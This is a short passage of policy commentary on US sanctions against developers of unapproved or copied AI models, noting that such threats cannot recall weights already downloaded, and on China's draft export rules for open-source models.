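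Congress could also threaten developers of unapproved models with sanctions. The draft House bill on copying would have the US government consider putting offenders on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or using the president's emergency economic powers against them. Similar threats might worry a company with American customers or suppliers, but they would not remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A developer that already expects sanctions also has little more to lose by publishing its weights.

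China's government is best placed to stop the release of a Chinese model, but its draft export rules may allow the export of open-source models under automatic licences.
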